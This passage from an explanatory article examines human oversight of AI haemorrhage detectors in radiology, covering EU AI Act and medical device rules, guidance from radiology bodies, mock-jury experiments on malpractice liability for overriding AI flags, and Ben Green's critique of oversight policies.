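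A separate European Commission proposal, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would revise the EU's medical device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing, the device rules would become the main framework, and the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union. If the proposal becomes law before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly to a haemorrhage detector.

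During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament had already tried to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list, where the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI medical devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk obligations. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, regrets that the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed and now looks to the device-law revision. Manufacturers have a reasonable case against proving the same thing twice, but it matters more to a radiologist whether the device rules would contain an equally specific duty to let her understand and override the tool.

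The revised Article 4 already requires hospitals to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems, taking account of the staff's training and the patients concerned. Hospitals don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy, so a training session could be enough to comply, even if it doesn't show that anyone can recognise the tool's usual false alarms.

### What professional bodies add

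The American College of Radiology's advice applies most directly to a single scan. Under its AI practice parameter, a qualified reader should interpret an AI output before anyone passes it on.

In 2024 the College and the European Society of Radiology also joined three other societies in publishing *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement that covers what to check before buying a tool and how to monitor its safety and stability afterwards. Most of that work is the department's responsibility, but it depends partly on radiologists recording errors as they find them. In 2025 the European society published recommendations on applying the AI Act, covering AI literacy, human oversight and hospitals' duties.

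In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' 2021 guidance on integrating AI with reporting workflows focuses on how AI results reach the software radiologists use to view scans and write reports. This affects oversight because a radiologist can't weigh a result that appears in a system she doesn't have open.

Under the guidance, the radiologist remains responsible for the signed report, but radiologists disagree about who should answer for an AI error. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome caused by an AI system. Another 41 per cent favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

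### How mock jurors judge a missed bleed

In American malpractice law, a jury may have to decide whether a radiologist used the care and skill that radiologists ordinarily use in similar circumstances. Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI result affects that judgement in a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*. One group of 652 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 judged one who had missed a cancer on chest imaging.

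Participants read one of five versions of their case. The table gives the share who sided with the patient or family, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
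| AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged a bleed that the radiologist had missed, the share of participants who sided against her was 16.6 percentage points higher than in the version without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls this an "AI penalty". When the AI also missed the bleed, the difference from the version without AI was not statistically significant unless participants learned the AI's error rate.

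Bernstein suggested to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, that people tend to overestimate AI's accuracy. That would explain why participants became more lenient after learning that half the flags were wrong.

The jurors may have given the 1 per cent figure too much weight, though. It may be low only because bleeding is rare among the patients scanned, yet it could make a bleed that the tool missed seem almost impossible to see. To judge what the tool's miss implied about the radiologist's, a juror would also need to know the tool's sensitivity, ideally for bleeds of that size and type.

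The same researchers, with colleagues at Penn State and Seton Hall, then tested whether the order of reading mattered, and published the experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case they used. A 50-year-old had signs of a stroke, and the treating doctor needed to exclude bleeding before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received t-PA, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage.

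The 282 participants each read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the second, he read it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion. Participants then decided whether he had met his duty of care.

After the single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) found against the radiologist, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) after the double read. The difference of 22 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 11 to 33) is unlikely to be due to chance. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after one read, but the published counts show they were 41 per cent more likely.

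The rate after the double read was close to the 56.3 per cent found without AI in the earlier experiment. The double read therefore seems to have removed most of the penalty for rejecting a correct flag, although the two rates come from separate groups of participants.

It is less clear why. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward the deliberate process of a double read, while a single read may look like passive deference to the AI. The second half of this explanation fits badly, because the radiologist who read once had disagreed with the AI. Participants may have thought that two looks showed more care than one. The double read also differed from the single read in both the number of readings and whether the first came before the AI's flag. Testing a third version, with two readings after the flag, would help separate these effects.

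Earlier experiments found people more accepting of doctors who used AI. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that Tobia and colleagues concluded that potential jurors viewed the use of AI in precision medicine surprisingly favourably. Those experiments concerned treatment advice, so they offer little evidence of how jurors would judge a radiologist who overlooked a bleed on a scan.

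### The pressure to agree

Baird concludes from the results that a radiologist who wrongly rejects an AI tool's flag gives the patient's lawyer useful evidence, so "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He expects this to lead to needless tests and follow-up scans for some patients. Radiologists may already feel pressure to agree with the tool, since about a third of those surveyed in the veterans' network felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it.

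If radiologists had agreed with the AI and reported a bleed on all 305 disputed flags in the Moscow data, they would have avoided 12 missed bleeds but made 293 false reports. Few radiologists would go that far. A more likely response is to write "small haemorrhage cannot be excluded" and recommend another scan, even after identifying the marked spot as calcium. If the patient is waiting for t-PA, that sentence could delay or prevent treatment he needs.

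Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that fear of a lawsuit could also strengthen automation bias, which his team has seen in its work with radiologists.

These experiments tested only missed findings. Participants never judged a radiologist who had accepted a false AI flag and caused a patient to lose the protection of an anticoagulant. Jurors might judge that harshly too, so agreeing with the AI could be less safe legally than these results suggest.

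The double-read result suggests that looking again at the marked slices and logging both readings is a better form of protection. This is already good practice, and it leaves the radiologist free to reject the flag.

### How far to trust a mock jury

Participants in the *Nature Health* experiment read a short case online. At a real trial, radiologists for each side would testify about whether a competent colleague should have seen the bleed, lawyers would challenge them, and the jurors would discuss the case before deciding. Expert testimony could easily matter more to the jurors than the number of times the radiologist had looked at the scan.

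The participants also judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A patient who sues must show that the error caused the harm, and a court may have to divide responsibility among the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer. These questions could change who pays, even if the jury found the radiologist careless.

As Penn State points out, most malpractice cases end in private settlements, and those that reach court take years. Hypothetical cases are therefore useful, because lawyers negotiate partly on what they expect a jury to do. The percentages shouldn't be read as a radiologist's chance of losing a case. The differences between versions are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to versions, but they come from a few written scenarios and largely from one research group. They also carry over poorly to countries such as England, where a judge normally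 decides a medical negligence claim without a jury.

### Do these rules ask for something people can't do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, reviewed 41 policies and raised the more basic objection that people often cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight can then make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto the person who was supposed to catch them. Green proposed that before a government agency relies on an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

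He was writing about government decisions, but his argument also applies well when an AI tool clears a head CT. Under Article 14, the radiologist should remain aware of automation bias, but nobody has shown that awareness alone prevents it. Experienced breast screeners found far fewer cancers when the AI had wrongly cleared a mammogram. If a radiologist misses a thin subdural bleed after the AI clears the scan, the hospital can truthfully point to her training, her authority to override the AI and her signature, but none of these would have made the bleed easier to see.

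Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible but unable to prevent harm, and they cite Green on oversight that may not be humanly possible. They reply that effective oversight depends on conditions an organisation can provide, including time, training, clear responsibilities and an interface that shows when the system may be wrong. A radiologist's failure without these conditions does not show that oversight is impossible.

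The reply is convincing for many false flags, since the neuroradiologists in Kim's experiment resisted false aneurysm marks. It is weaker when the tool misses a faint bleed, because more authority doesn't help a radiologist who has no reason to suspect an error. Better information might help her, but warning systems such as Stanford's have shown gains only in simulations. Green therefore seems right to demand evidence before deployment, and a hospital could provide part of it by testing its radiologists with the tool on scans that the tool gets wrong.

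The two kinds of result also take very different amounts of time to check. On a night with 40 head CTs and four flags, an extra minute for each flag would add four minutes. The other 36 scans would each need a full reading, as if there were no tool. A hospital that bought the software expecting clear results to shorten those readings would be taking away the time its radiologists need to catch the tool's misses.
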